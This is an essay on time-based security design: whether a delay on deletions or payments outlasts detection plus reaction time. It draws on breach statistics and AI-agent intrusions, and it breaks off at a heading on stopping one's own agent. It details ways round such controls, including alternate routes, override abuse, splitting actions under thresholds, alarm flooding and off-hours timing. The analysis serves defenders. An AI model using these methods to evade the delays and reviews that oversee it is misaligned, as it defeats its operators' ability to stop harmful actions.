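When software becomes part of a tested barrier, attackers may be able to open it without a drill. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2016) describes how a hacker called Plore worked out the codes of two electronic safe locks that UL had designated Type 1 High Security. He found one code by measuring the lock's power consumption and the other by timing the lock's operations.

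Nine years later, Schneier (2025) reported a worse case in a second post with the same title. Mark Omo and James Rowley had found two ways to open safes with Securam ProLogic locks. One method abuses an unlocking feature meant for locksmiths. Omo said that he could find the code on the spot without any special hardware. WIRED reported that eight brands of safe used the lock and that the manufacturer had no plans to update its software. P for the whole safe is therefore the time it takes to type in a code, even if the steel around the lock could still resist a drill for 15 minutes.

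A burglar who cuts through one safe has to start again on the next, but once someone finds a flaw in a program, anyone who learns of it can use it on every copy. The first attack may come before defenders know the flaw exists. In September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take full control of a ticketing system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. Defenders also have little time after a flaw is announced, because attackers begin scanning for it within 15 minutes, according to the *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

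Testing therefore gives weaker evidence about software than about safes. If a company hires people to break into its network and they succeed in four hours, it learns that P is at most four hours against attackers of their skill. If they fail for two weeks, it still doesn't know that P is at least two weeks, because the next intruder may know a flaw that they did not and get in within seconds. A safe test is stronger evidence because the next burglar with the same drill will not cut the same steel a hundred times faster than UL's testers, who had the drawings.

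Schwartau's answer is to count P as zero even after repairs, so a company that followed it alone would have no reason to repair anything. Repeated testing does find weaknesses to repair. Palo Alto Networks recommends continuous testing by simulated attackers because occasional audits rarely catch how access rights and settings drift between audits. A designer can test the software to remove known weaknesses and still count its P as zero.

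### Attack speed as a substitute

Defenders who want a better estimate than zero can look at how long real intruders take. The security company CrowdStrike publishes an average breakout time, which is the time an intruder needs to move from the first compromised computer to another on the same network. Stopping the intruder before then is much easier because the defenders have only one machine to isolate. CrowdStrike (2018) put the average at 1 hour 58 minutes for the incidents it observed in 2017. CrowdStrike (2026) put it at 29 minutes for 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

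The fall was uneven. TechTarget reported that CrowdStrike's average for 2018 was 4 hours 37 minutes, more than double the year before. The first and last figures in the series are also not quite comparable, because the 2025 figure covers only eCrime and leaves out government spies, who can be very fast. Russian state groups needed an average of under 19 minutes in 2018, according to MSP Channel's *Threat report reveals adversary rankings*. The recent decline is more consistent. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) lists averages of 84, 62, 48 and 29 minutes for 2022 to 2025.

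CrowdStrike used to recommend a target to go with these times, the 1-10-60 rule. Defenders were to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in 10 and remediate it in 60. Investigation is assessment, so in the terms used here D is 11 minutes and R is 60, or 71 minutes altogether. If the 60 minutes already include the earlier stages, D + R is 60. The table subtracts both totals from the average breakout time:

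| Year of the attacks | Average breakout time | Minutes to spare if D + R is 71 | Minutes to spare if D + R is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 118 minutes | 47 | 58 |
| 2018 | 277 minutes | 206 | 217 |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | 13 | 24 |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −9 | 2 |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23 | −12 |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −42 | −31 |

A team that met the target exactly would have been faster than the average intruder until 2022 and slower from 2024 on. Within a minute, it would have been too late to stop the 27-second intruder.

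CrowdStrike has since given up the target, which Adam Meyers, its head of counter-adversary operations, called "kind of dead" (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*). The company is also moving away from breakout time, and its executives have not agreed on a replacement. Meyers explains that human intruders issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes him as saying that one group's agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, and that he meant whole intrusions that take minutes from start to finish. In July 2026, Amazon recorded an AI agent completing one such attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds on a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract intruders (Columbus, 2026).

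Breakout usually comes before the harm itself, so using breakout time for P is cautious. Palo Alto Networks measures the time from the first compromise to confirmed data theft, which is closer to the harm. Its incident response team, Unit 42, handled more than 750 major incidents in 2025. According to the full report, the fastest quarter of thefts that year took up to 72 minutes, though the company has described this figure as the time in its "fastest cases". In 2024, the fastest quarter took up to 285 minutes. About 22 per cent of the thefts in 2025 took less than an hour. The median that year was two days, and a defender who planned for the median would have been too late in half of the cases.

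All of these figures come from companies that sell faster detection and response, and cover only the incidents those companies saw. Unit 42's cases are those in which the victim's team called for help, so attacks that a good team stopped early are missing. Average breakout time may also be biased, because an intruder stopped on the first machine has no breakout time to include. As defenders get faster, they stop more of the slow intruders, and the average for the rest falls even if no attacker has sped up.

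This bias is unlikely to account for the whole decline. Microsoft also reports that AI has cut some stages of an attack, such as finding passwords and moving between machines, from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). For setting P, though, the fastest attacks matter more than the exact trend, because those are the ones that defenders lose to. If R includes the time a person needs to react, 27 seconds leads to the same design as Schwartau's zero.

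### Ways round an imposed delay

An AI agent cannot shorten a four-hour hold by working faster. But if it can issue 1,500 commands an hour, it can try 6,000 during the hold, and any of them might reveal a way to avoid it.

Often there is a second route to the same result. A company may hold every deletion for a day when the request comes through its application, while an administrator's console deletes the same records at once. An attacker might also destroy the encryption key, which makes the records unreadable without deleting anything, or shorten the period for which the company keeps them and let the system clear them out itself. P is the time along the quickest route:

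P = the shortest time in which any available route leads to the harm

If the queue takes 24 hours and the console takes two minutes, P is two minutes.

The company may not know all its routes. In one investigation, Unit 42 found nearly 100 additional outside services connected to an organisation's customer database. Many were dormant or unmonitored, or belonged to people who had left. Any service with the right to change records is a possible route, even if nobody has used it for years. A delay is therefore safest as close as possible to the harm, for instance in the database itself, which every request must reach whichever program sent it. The designer can then measure P directly, as physical engineers do, by requesting a harmless test deletion through each known route and timing how long it takes to happen. The test needs repeating whenever a new service is connected.

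Protection can also end early because somebody usually has the authority to shorten the delay. There are good reasons for this. *Safes, Locks, and Override Codes* (2007) discusses a ten-year-old boy who locked himself into a gun safe in a shop and got out because the safe had an override code. A bank that holds a payment for a day may need to release it early to complete a house purchase. But whoever controls the override can also reduce P. An administrator can approve his own request, set the waiting period to zero or move the system clock forward. In Ozkutuk and Chirayath's simulation, an insider helped the attackers more by removing a delay from the weakest path than by removing a sensor.

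Even a loyal administrator is a risk, because an outsider who steals his password gains the same powers. In 65 per cent of Unit 42's cases, the attacker first got in through identity-based techniques, such as using stolen passwords. Unit 42 also examined more than 680,000 cloud identities, which include programs as well as people, and found that 99 per cent had more permissions than they needed. An AI agent with an administrator's rights poses a similar risk. If the agent can both request a deletion and approve it early, the delay does not protect against a fault in the agent or against anyone who takes control of it.

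One remedy is to apply the same delay to any request to shorten it. Suppose payments wait 24 hours and a change to that setting takes effect after one hour. An attacker with administrator rights can set the delay to zero, wait an hour and send the money, so P is one hour. If the change also has to wait 24 hours, the attacker gains nothing by making it, and the defenders have a second request to notice. Changes that lengthen the delay can take effect immediately. For urgent cases, the system can require a second person to approve an early release, but this helps only if one stolen account cannot act as both people.

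If a delay applies only to actions at or above a certain size, an attacker can avoid it by splitting a large action into small ones. For example, if a bank holds only payments of $10,000 or more, an attacker can send 50 payments of $9,900 and take $495,000 without triggering the hold. At 1,500 commands an hour, sending them takes two minutes. Similarly, if a rule delays the deletion of a folder but not of the files in it, an attacker can delete the files individually.

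The threshold should apply to a running total. Suppose the bank lets no more than $10,000 leave without delay in any 24-hour period, and D + R is under 24 hours. The attacker can then take at most $10,000 before the defenders stop him, provided he raises an alarm at the start. The total has to cover every account he might control, since 50 accounts with separate limits would let him take $500,000.

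Finally, the harm may come before the step that the company has chosen to delay. Many firms worry most about attackers who delete their files or encrypt them for ransom, and a day's hold on mass changes would help against that. But no hold on changes, however long, stops attackers from copying the files and threatening to publish them. In 2025 attackers encrypted data in 78 per cent of Unit 42's extortion cases, down from 92 per cent a year earlier, and some victims received demands while they still had full access to their systems. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike observed, the attacker began copying data within four minutes of breaking in. The delay has to come before the first step that nobody can undo, which for confidential data is the export.

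## Estimating detection time

Someone who puts a 24-hour delay on deletions knows how long the protection lasts, but not how soon anybody will recognise a malicious request. That detection time (D) has three parts:

D = time until the attack becomes visible + time until a sensor or reviewer picks it up + time to assess it

Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a company's customer records and the request goes into a queue. The request takes 15 minutes to appear in the monitoring system. An employee checks for new requests every four hours and needs 20 minutes to find out whether anybody authorised this one. If the request appears just after she has checked, D is 4 hours 35 minutes. If an automatic detector raised an alarm as soon as the request appeared, D would be 35 minutes, more than half of it spent on assessment.

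### Checks at intervals

A check every N hours adds up to N hours to the detection time D. The average is N/2 for requests that arrive at random, since each is equally likely to wait any time from zero to N. But an attacker who knows the timetable can send a request just after a check and gain the full N hours every time, so the designer should use N in the rule, not N/2.

Uneven gaps make the average worse than it looks. If someone checks at 9 a.m. from Monday to Friday, there are five checks in 168 hours, or one every 33.6 hours, and half of that is 16.8. The true average wait is longer because three sevenths of the week fall in the gap between Friday and Monday:

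3/7 × 36 hours + 4/7 × 12 hours = 22.3 hours

The worst case is 72 hours, for a request sent just after 9 a.m. on a Friday.

A reviewer can also look at a harmful request and fail to recognise it. If she spots four out of five, a single check leaves a 20 per cent chance of a miss, and three checks leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent. A company that wants to catch 99 per cent of harmful requests therefore has to allow for three checks, which take up to 12 hours if they are four hours apart. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the checks as independent. A request that looked legitimate at noon will probably look legitimate at four o'clock too, especially to the same person.

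### Requests that nobody can see

An imposed delay doesn't help if the people who could cancel the pending action can't see it. Suppose a company holds deletions for 24 hours, but the report its staff read at 9 a.m. lists only completed deletions. An attacker requests a deletion at 6 p.m. on Monday. The system carries it out at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, and the staff read about it on Wednesday morning, 39 hours after the request. If the company extends the delay to 72 hours, they read about it after 87 hours. Protection time and detection time (D) both rise by 48 hours, so the staff are still 15 hours too late. The remedy is to list pending deletions in the morning report.

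Farhang and Grossklags reached a similar result in their game between an attacker and a defender, where a check finds nothing until the attack has succeeded. If the defender checks often enough, the attacker's average time in control of the system is half a checking interval plus the time needed to detect and repair the damage, regardless of the protection time.

Real intruders look for places where they will go undetected. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for clients, describes intruders who settle in routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which usually lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. Others attack hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual computers on one machine, and copy a virtual computer's disk without logging in to that computer. Faster reviewers would not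 help against either method, because they would have nothing to review. Some intruders also wipe the logs. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and raising an alarm when a log unexpectedly stops, so that the attempt to hide is noticed.

### The 2017 study of incident data

The main attempt to find real values for all three times in the rule is by Farhang and Grossklags. They used the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of reports on data breaches up to 2016. Contributors had to give the year of each incident, but every other detail about timing was optional. The numbers shrank quickly:

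| Reports | Number |
|---|---|
| All incidents | 5,856 |
| Involving hacking or malicious software | 1,795 |
| Of these, with any timing besides the incident date | 473 |
| With an exact discovery time | 150 |
| With an exact containment time | 59 |
| With an exact time to data theft | 5 |

Many victims who reported a discovery time gave only a unit, such as "months". The exact times reported ranged from 10 hours to six years, with a mean of 198 days. Defenders discovered 23 per cent of the attacks within 20 days, 33 per cent within 60 days, and about 72 per cent in less than the mean time.

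A designer who used the mean of 198 days for D would overestimate detection time for nearly three quarters of these attacks and underestimate it for the rest. Those remaining attacks often took far longer to detect, which raises the mean. Leaving out the single six-year case lowers it to about 185 days.

The time to data theft is the closest thing in the database to protection time (P). These are the five incidents that have one:

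| Date of incident | Time to data theft | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 2 days | "Days" |
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

In the four cases with comparable figures for P and D, the thieves had the data before they were discovered, so P was shorter than D alone. Farhang and Grossklags treat this as a very preliminary sign that protection time is usually shorter than detection time, and five cases can hardly support a stronger conclusion. The sample is also biased in the same way as Unit 42's, because it leaves out thefts that defenders stopped in time.

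The containment times are difficult to interpret. The database defines them as running from the first compromise until the victim has contained the attack, so they should be longer than the discovery times, but in many entries they are shorter. One breach is recorded as taking six months to discover and eight days to contain. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that many victims reported only their recovery time, which would make these figures closer to reaction time (R). The mean containment time was about 10 days, excluding one case that lasted ten years.

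They looked for better data elsewhere and found little. Neither the Web Hacking Incidents Database nor the breach list of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation, contained protection, detection or reaction times. Their study is more useful for showing how little anyone had recorded than for supplying values for the rule.

### How long intruders go unnoticed now

More recent figures come mostly from companies that investigate break-ins. They publish dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone detects him. Mandiant gives these figures for its 2025 investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours:

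| Kind of case | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) |
| Break-ins using BRICKSTORM | 393 days (mean) |

The IT workers are North Koreans who get remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen identities. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back in. They install it on devices that ordinary security software does not cover.

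The median for all cases was 11 days in 2024. Mandiant attributes the rise to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026*, the company's post announcing the figures, that attackers have probably become better at evading defences. Yet the share of victims who found the first evidence themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent in the same year. A longer median does not necessarily mean that detection has become worse, because a company that succeeds in finding an intruder from two years ago adds a very long case to the statistics.

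The 198 days in the old study and the 14 days now also can't be compared directly, so they don't show that detection has become 14 times faster. One figure is a mean and the other a median, and public breach reports cover different victims from those who hire Mandiant.

The largest current collection of breaches is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), in which the American telecommunications company analyses more than 22,000 breaches from the year to October 2025. Its chronicle of the year includes a Chinese-linked group that had kept its access to a network for four years. The same report has a figure that shows how much D depends on when the clock starts. Among ransomware victims whose passwords or other login details had leaked in the preceding year, half had suffered a leak within 95 days before the attackers named them publicly. If the attack began with such a leak,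 D could be about three months. If it began when the intruder first logged in, D might be a few days. (The figures do not establish that the attackers used the leaked details.)

### Why the averages mislead

The statistics include only attacks that somebody has noticed. Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported and that "many more are as yet unknown by the victim". The missing cases are skewed toward well-hidden intrusions, which stay out of the data longer. This bias is stronger for recent attacks. A break-in from December 2016 could appear in the 2017 study only if somebody discovered it within a few months, so the study could not include slower discoveries from that period.

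Even when investigators know about an attack, they may not know when it started. Many companies keep logs for 90 days. If an intruder using BRICKSTORM stays for the average of 393 days, the logs from his first 303 days are gone by the time anyone finds him. Some intruders also clear logs or falsify the dates on files. Kutscher points out that network devices have little storage, so investigators often find few traces on them. Investigators who date the break-in from the earliest surviving trace will underestimate the dwell time.

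Some recorded dates are wrong. The longest discovery time in the 2017 study is six years, for an incident dated October 2014. That would put its discovery in 2020, three years after the study appeared. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that October 2014 is when the victim discovered the breach. An entry dated August 2015 with a discovery time of two years probably has the same error, since the study came out in May 2017.

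The end of a dwell time can also be misleading, because the defenders don't always bring it about. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and 44 per cent of those involving ransomware, the victim first heard of the break-in from the attacker. In these cases, the dwell time ends when the attackers are ready to ask for money. If they finish their work in two days instead of ten, it falls by eight days even though the defenders have noticed nothing. Applying the rule requires knowing how soon the defenders would have noticed if the attackers had kept quiet, which cannot be determined from the data.

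A few very long cases affect a median less than a mean, but Mandiant's median of 14 days would still be too short an estimate for half of the detected intruders and all of the undetected ones.

These dwell times describe intruders in whole networks, and in most cases nobody was watching for them at a particular point. Reviewers of a payment queue know exactly where to look, so dwell times are not an estimate of D for a delayed payment. They are still a reason not to assume that people notice intruders quickly.

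### Late detection and no detection

A longer delay helps against late detection but not against an attack that nobody would ever notice. If one harmful request in twenty would never be noticed, the detection time D has no finite average. Averaging only the other nineteen gives a finite figure but omits the cases in which the attacker is certain to win. Farhang and Grossklags exclude undetected attacks from their game and leave them for future work.

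Detection is better described by the share of attacks that the defenders have recognised after each length of time. Suppose a company sends 100 harmless test requests that imitate attacks, and its reviewers recognise 80 of them within four hours, 94 within a day and 95 within a week. Ignoring reaction time, a one-day delay gives the reviewers a chance to stop 14 more attacks than a four-hour delay would, and extending the delay to a week adds only one more. No delay would help with the last five, so they should be recorded as misses rather than as very long detection times.

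Antivirus software has shown the same pattern. Farhang and Grossklags cite a report by the security company Damballa, in which a leading antivirus product scanned more than 200,000 malware samples over six months. The product missed almost half of them on the day it received them and still had not detected 15 per cent after 180 days.

Catching the attacks in such a group usually takes a new kind of evidence. According to Verizon, some employers learned that their North Korean impostors were among their best new recruits, so another month of reviewing their work would have revealed nothing. Amazon caught impostors by an unusual lag of 110 milliseconds in their keystrokes, which it used to block more than 1,800 attempts to infiltrate the company.

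A victim can discover a security problem without learning whether an attack took place. Companies sometimes put a database on the internet without access controls. Verizon reports that these databases are usually found by security researchers, who try to warn the owner. Nobody knows how often someone else had already copied the data. The company can record when it learned of the mistake, but it may never find out about a theft.

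### False alarms and the backlog

A very sensitive detector reduces the number of attacks that nobody notices, but it can also produce more alarms than people are able to assess. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a company's software and AI agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful. The detector raises an alarm for 99 per cent of harmful actions and, by mistake, for 1 per cent of harmless ones:

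- Real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 a day
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 a day
- Total: about 101 a day, of which 0.98 per cent are real

A detector that correctly classifies 99 per cent of harmful actions and 99 per cent of harmless ones can still be wrong in 99 per cent of its alarms when harmless actions are far more common. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would nearly always be right, so reviewers have little incentive to read them.

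If each alarm takes ten minutes to assess, the day's 101 alarms take nearly 17 hours. One reviewer working eight hours can assess 48 of them, and the other 53 join the backlog. After ten days about 530 alarms are waiting, or 11 days' work. If she takes them in order of arrival, a real alarm on the tenth day waits 11 days for assessment, and one on the twentieth day waits 22. D keeps growing, so no fixed delay can satisfy the rule. If she takes the newest first, she assesses some alarms quickly but never reaches others, and any real alarms among those go undetected. Adding a second reviewer still leaves a small shortfall, since two people can assess only 96 alarms a day.

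Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, there would be about 11 alarms a day, which would take less than two hours to check, so the queue would be manageable. But reducing false alarms usually means raising the threshold for all alarms, which makes the detector miss more harmful actions. If its sensitivity fell from 99 to 90 per cent, it would miss one harmful action every ten days instead of one every hundred days.

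Attackers make this choice harder by behaving like administrators. Verizon found a 240 per cent rise in the use of legitimate remote management software in system intrusions, its term for more complex break-ins. An alarm for every use of such software would catch those intruders, but it would also go off whenever the company's own technicians used it. Mandiant recommends giving staff a fixed set of approved tools, so that any other tool stands out.

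Reviewing alarms in order of apparent seriousness works only if serious attacks look serious from the beginning. Mandiant describes criminals who break in with common malicious software and hand over their access to another group, which may then deploy ransomware. The median time to that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An alarm about the common software may therefore be the only warning before the second group gets in, but a reviewer who sorts by seriousness would leave it until last. Mandiant advises companies to treat these routine alarms as urgent, which lengthens the urgent queue. Mandiant also recommends combining related alarms so that analysts can judge them together.

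Reviewers need spare capacity even when they can keep up on average, because alarms arrive unevenly. Suppose someone is on duty around the clock and can assess 144 alarms a day at ten minutes each. If alarms arrive at random and each assessment takes the same time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

Average wait = review time × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast:

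| Alarms a day | Share of time busy (u) | Average wait before assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 70% | 12 minutes |
| 130 | 90% | 46 minutes |
| 140 | 97% | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 144 or more | 100% | No stable value |

An attacker can cause this overload on purpose. Adding 43 false alarms a day would raise the reviewer's load from a manageable 101 to the limit of 144. The attacker could also set off all 43 at once and send the harmful request immediately afterwards. A reviewer who took the alarms in order would need more than seven hours to reach the real one, by which time a four-hour delay would have run out. An AI agent that issued 1,500 commands an hour could set off the alarms in less than two minutes.

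Criminals already use floods of messages in a related way. Verizon describes attackers who flood a company's employees with suspicious emails by signing them up for spam, then contact them through Microsoft Teams, posing as the help desk. The employees accept the offer of help and give the attackers access to their computers. The attackers use the spam to make their offer believable, but it would also overwhelm anyone checking reports of suspicious email.

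Grouping an account's alarms into one case would defeat the simplest version of the attack on the review queue, because the reviewer could assess all 43 alarms together. But if the attacker set off the false alarms from one account and sent the harmful request from another, the reviewer would still have to recognise that the alarms and the request were connected.

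## Estimating reaction time

Detection ends when a reviewer recognises a request as malicious. Reaction time (R) is how long the attack then continues before somebody stops it. Schwartau divides it into notification (telling someone), transit (getting that person to a place where they can act) and rectification (fixing the problem). In his company network, these took two, five and two minutes.

His three parts suit a technician who may act on his own judgement. In many organisations the technician needs permission first, and he may then press the right button and find that it didn't work. Splitting R into five steps allows for both:

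R = notify + reach someone with authority + decide + carry out the stop + confirm that it worked

| Step | Ends when | What can make it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The message has reached whoever is on call | It went to an inbox that nobody reads at night |
| Reach someone with authority | A person who may order the stop is on the line | That person is asleep, on a plane or has left the company |
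| Decide | That person has given the order | Stopping the attack would also stop legitimate work |
| Carry out the stop | The cancellation or shutdown has taken effect | The only employee with the password is somewhere else |
| Confirm | A check shows that the harm can no longer happen | Nobody knows what to check |

A chain of reliable steps can still be unreliable. If each of the five steps has a 5 per cent chance of going badly, and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. In practice the steps tend to be slow at the same time. At night, for example, nobody may be reading the inbox and the manager may be asleep. The designer should therefore add up the slow times for the five steps, not the usual ones.

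Detection time (D) ends and reaction time (R) begins when someone assesses the alarm. SANS, a company that trains security staff, describes a scenario in which alarms with the wrong severity go off over a weekend and nobody pages the person on call. The weekend counts toward D because nobody has assessed the alarms. If an analyst had assessed them and then emailed an empty office, it would count toward R.

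### A fast reaction on a Saturday night

Eindhoven University of Technology had people on duty when intruders were in its network in January 2025. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that monitored the network, saw suspicious activity at about 22:00 on a Saturday. Its analysts confirmed that there was an intruder, judged the threat imminent and started an emergency procedure already agreed with the university, which they phoned at about 22:50. By 23:15 everyone had agreed to cut all of the university's network connections, according to Cursor's *Mayday. "There's someone in our network that we don't know"*, an account in the university's news outlet.

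The decision to act on the 27,000-person network took at most 25 minutes from the phone call. The 50 minutes before the call cover both assessment, which is part of detection time (D), and notification, which is part of reaction time (R). To measure its own R, a team has to record the minute its analysts became sure.

The university's staff closed the intruder's accounts one at a time before they cut the connections, but a new account appeared for each one they closed. The time it took to close an account would have been a short but useless estimate of reaction time (R), because closing one did not stop the attack.

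The reaction was quick, but the intruders had already been in the university's network for five days before anyone noticed them, as Dutch News' *Hackers who attacked TU Eindhoven went undetected for five days* (2025) reported. Fox-IT thought they were probably a ransomware group, so the university was lucky that they had not yet finished their attack.

### When the attack has really stopped

In a test by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the defenders' quick reaction did not stop the attack. CISA's red team, which imitates attackers, used the same methods against two organisations at the same time. Staff at one took between 2 and 20 minutes to isolate infected machines, while staff at the other never reacted. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the red team took over the whole Windows domain, the system that manages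 accounts and access, at both organisations.

Isolating a machine ends the reaction time (R) only if the attacker has no other access. For a delayed payment, the equivalent check is whether the payment has left the queue and whether the same account has requested another.

Reaction time (R) ends when the attack stops, but the designer has to leave time to check that it has stopped and to try again if it hasn't. Suppose cancelling a deletion takes 2 minutes, checking takes 10, and a second attempt by another method takes 15. If the first attempt works, R is 2 minutes, because the check happens after the attack has stopped. If it fails, R is 27 minutes, so the delay has to allow 27 minutes for reaction.

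A supplier's announcement that it has started to act is not confirmation either. *The Attack Ended Before the Escalation Did* (Wes, 2026) discusses attacks that flood a service with traffic until customers can't use it. The internet company Cloudflare found that 96 per cent of the network-layer attacks it observed in the third quarter of 2026 ended in under ten minutes. An important component can stay overloaded after the traffic ends, so Wes recommends timing the reaction until customers can use the service again.

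### The break-in at the Dutch institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) looks for security flaws in other people's systems and warns the owners. In September 2026, attackers broke into its helpdesk system and went from an ordinary account to full control of the server in seconds. They then reached other services and copied data, including volunteers' email addresses (Muncaster, 2026, *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*). DIVD concluded that the attackers used an AI agent, partly because the attack scripts contained notes in which the agent justified its actions.

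Detection reportedly took 19 minutes, the first response 19 hours and containment another 9 hours. These times are less certain than the rest of the story because neither Muncaster's article nor the case list of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, includes them, and they don't fit the published dates well. The list gives 22 September as the start of the case, DIVD-2026-00014, but Muncaster writes that the institute noticed suspicious activity on the 24th, at least 24 hours later. Either the break-in happened after the 22nd, or the 19 hours were counted from a later event.

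If the times are right, how they divide between D and R depends on what happened at minute 19:

| | D | R | D + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person recognised the attack at minute 19 | 19 minutes | 28 hours | About 28 hours |
| Software raised an alarm that nobody assessed until the first response | About 19 hours | 9 hours | About 28 hours |

Either way, a 24-hour hold would have run out about four hours before containment, but the remedy differs. The institute needed someone who could act sooner if a person had recognised the attack, or someone to read the alarm if only software had. Even nine hours of containment is nine times the one hour that CrowdStrike's abandoned 1-10-60 target allowed for remediation.

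The long wait is worse when the attacker is fast. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that in some of the attacks Unit 42 investigated, the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds once an AI agent took over from a human. At that rate, an agent could issue 72,000 commands in 28 hours. A human at the slower pace would need almost three weeks without sleep to issue as many.

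The institute is staffed by volunteers. DIVD had 172 at the end of 2025, most with day jobs in cybersecurity, according to its *A watchful eye in the digital world*. This may partly explain a slow first response, but the published dates aren't enough to confirm it. 22 September was a Tuesday and the 24th a Thursday, so the attack probably didn't happen on a weekend. But volunteers with jobs elsewhere may find a weekday morning as hard to cover as a company finds a Sunday night.

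The institute stopped the attackers from getting further. It credits its response team and the division of its network into separate parts, which kept an intruder on one server from reaching everything else.

Tim Burke, who runs the consulting firm Quest Technology Management, told Muncaster that organisations should know in advance who may order containment. A name on a list is not enough if that person can be out of reach. Suppose three people may give the order, and each has a 60 per cent chance of answering a call at night within 15 minutes. The chance that nobody answers is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, against 40 per cent with only one person. Calling all three at once takes 15 minutes at most, while calling them in turn can take 45. (The 6.4 per cent is too low if all three are at the same wedding.)

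The level of authority an action requires should also depend on how much harm it would do if taken by mistake. Disconnecting a university is a serious step, so it is reasonable to involve senior staff. If a reviewer cancels a pending payment by mistake, someone usually just has to request it again. Letting any reviewer cancel a pending action without asking removes two of the five steps from R.

### Nights, weekends and holidays

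Reaction time depends on the clock and the calendar:

R = wait until someone is available + time that person needs to react

The problem in responding to the hijacked Ethiopian Airlines flight ET-702 was the wait for the Swiss Air Force's office hours, which began 1 hour and 58 minutes after the plane landed in Geneva. A drill at ten in the morning would have measured how long the pilots took to get into the air, but not that wait. The airline's schedule largely determined the hour of the hijacking, but someone planning an attack from the ground could have chosen the hour.

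Consider a company whose staff work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and need 30 minutes to react. To keep the sum simple, suppose a detector recognises every attack at once. The week then has four nights of 16 hours without staff and one weekend of 64, the same 64 hours that Schwartau gives for notification. As with unevenly spaced checks, the longest gap weighs most in the average wait for attacks at random times:

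Average wait = (4 × 16² + 64²) ÷ (2 × 168) = 15.2 hours

Adding the 30 minutes gives an average R of 15.7 hours. A 24-hour delay is more than eight hours longer than this average, but it fails for any attack between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9:30 a.m. on Sunday, which is 40.5 hours, or 24 per cent of the week. If attacks came at random times, the company would react in time to about three out of four. But an attacker who knows the office hours can send every request on a Friday evening and succeed every time, so the designer has to use the longest R, which here is 64.5 hours.

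The company can shorten its longest reaction time without hiring a night shift. If someone also works from nine to five on Saturday and Sunday, which adds 16 staffed hours a week, the longest unstaffed gap falls to 16 hours and the longest reaction time falls by 48 hours, to 16.5 hours.

Holidays need a separate calculation. The group that attacked Maastricht University locked its files on Christmas Eve, according to Dutch News. In 2026 Christmas Day is a Friday. An office that closes at 5 p.m. on Christmas Eve and reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday will be empty for 88 hours, so a delay set for ordinary weekends would be a day too short.

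Several incidents in October 2026 also began or did their damage when few people were at work:

- An intruder got into eSignFlow, a Belgian service for signing documents, at 3:48 on a Thursday morning. The company established the incident at 9:30 on Friday and ended the intruder's access at 11:17. Lahousse (2026), in *Inbraak bij eSignFlow en miljarden weg bij Binance*, gives these times, which make D 29 hours 42 minutes and R 1 hour 47 minutes.
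- The same article describes how billions in cryptocurrency disappeared from the exchange Binance on a Thursday evening in about 20 minutes.
- Attackers switched the refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to defrost during the night after Sunday 11 October, as Lahousse (2026), in *Incident bij Albert Heijn en aanval op Franse koelingen*, reports. The shops had to throw out fresh food.

These cases don't establish that the attackers chose the hour. A 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours uncovered, so 76 per cent of attacks would fall outside office hours even if attackers picked times at random. A statistic that three quarters of attacks come at night or at weekends is therefore not evidence that attackers choose their time. Such evidence would have to be a clearly higher share, or a cluster of attacks just after offices close.

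The designer doesn't need that evidence to plan for the worst hour, since an attacker can freely choose it. AI agents also make ordinary weeknights more useful to attackers. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) reports that Unit 42 described an intrusion in which agents took under 10 hours to do what would normally be about two weeks of human work. Two weeks of work is hard to fit outside the defenders' office hours, but a 10-hour attack that starts at 5 p.m. ends at 3 a.m., six hours before anyone comes in.

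### Stopping one's own agent

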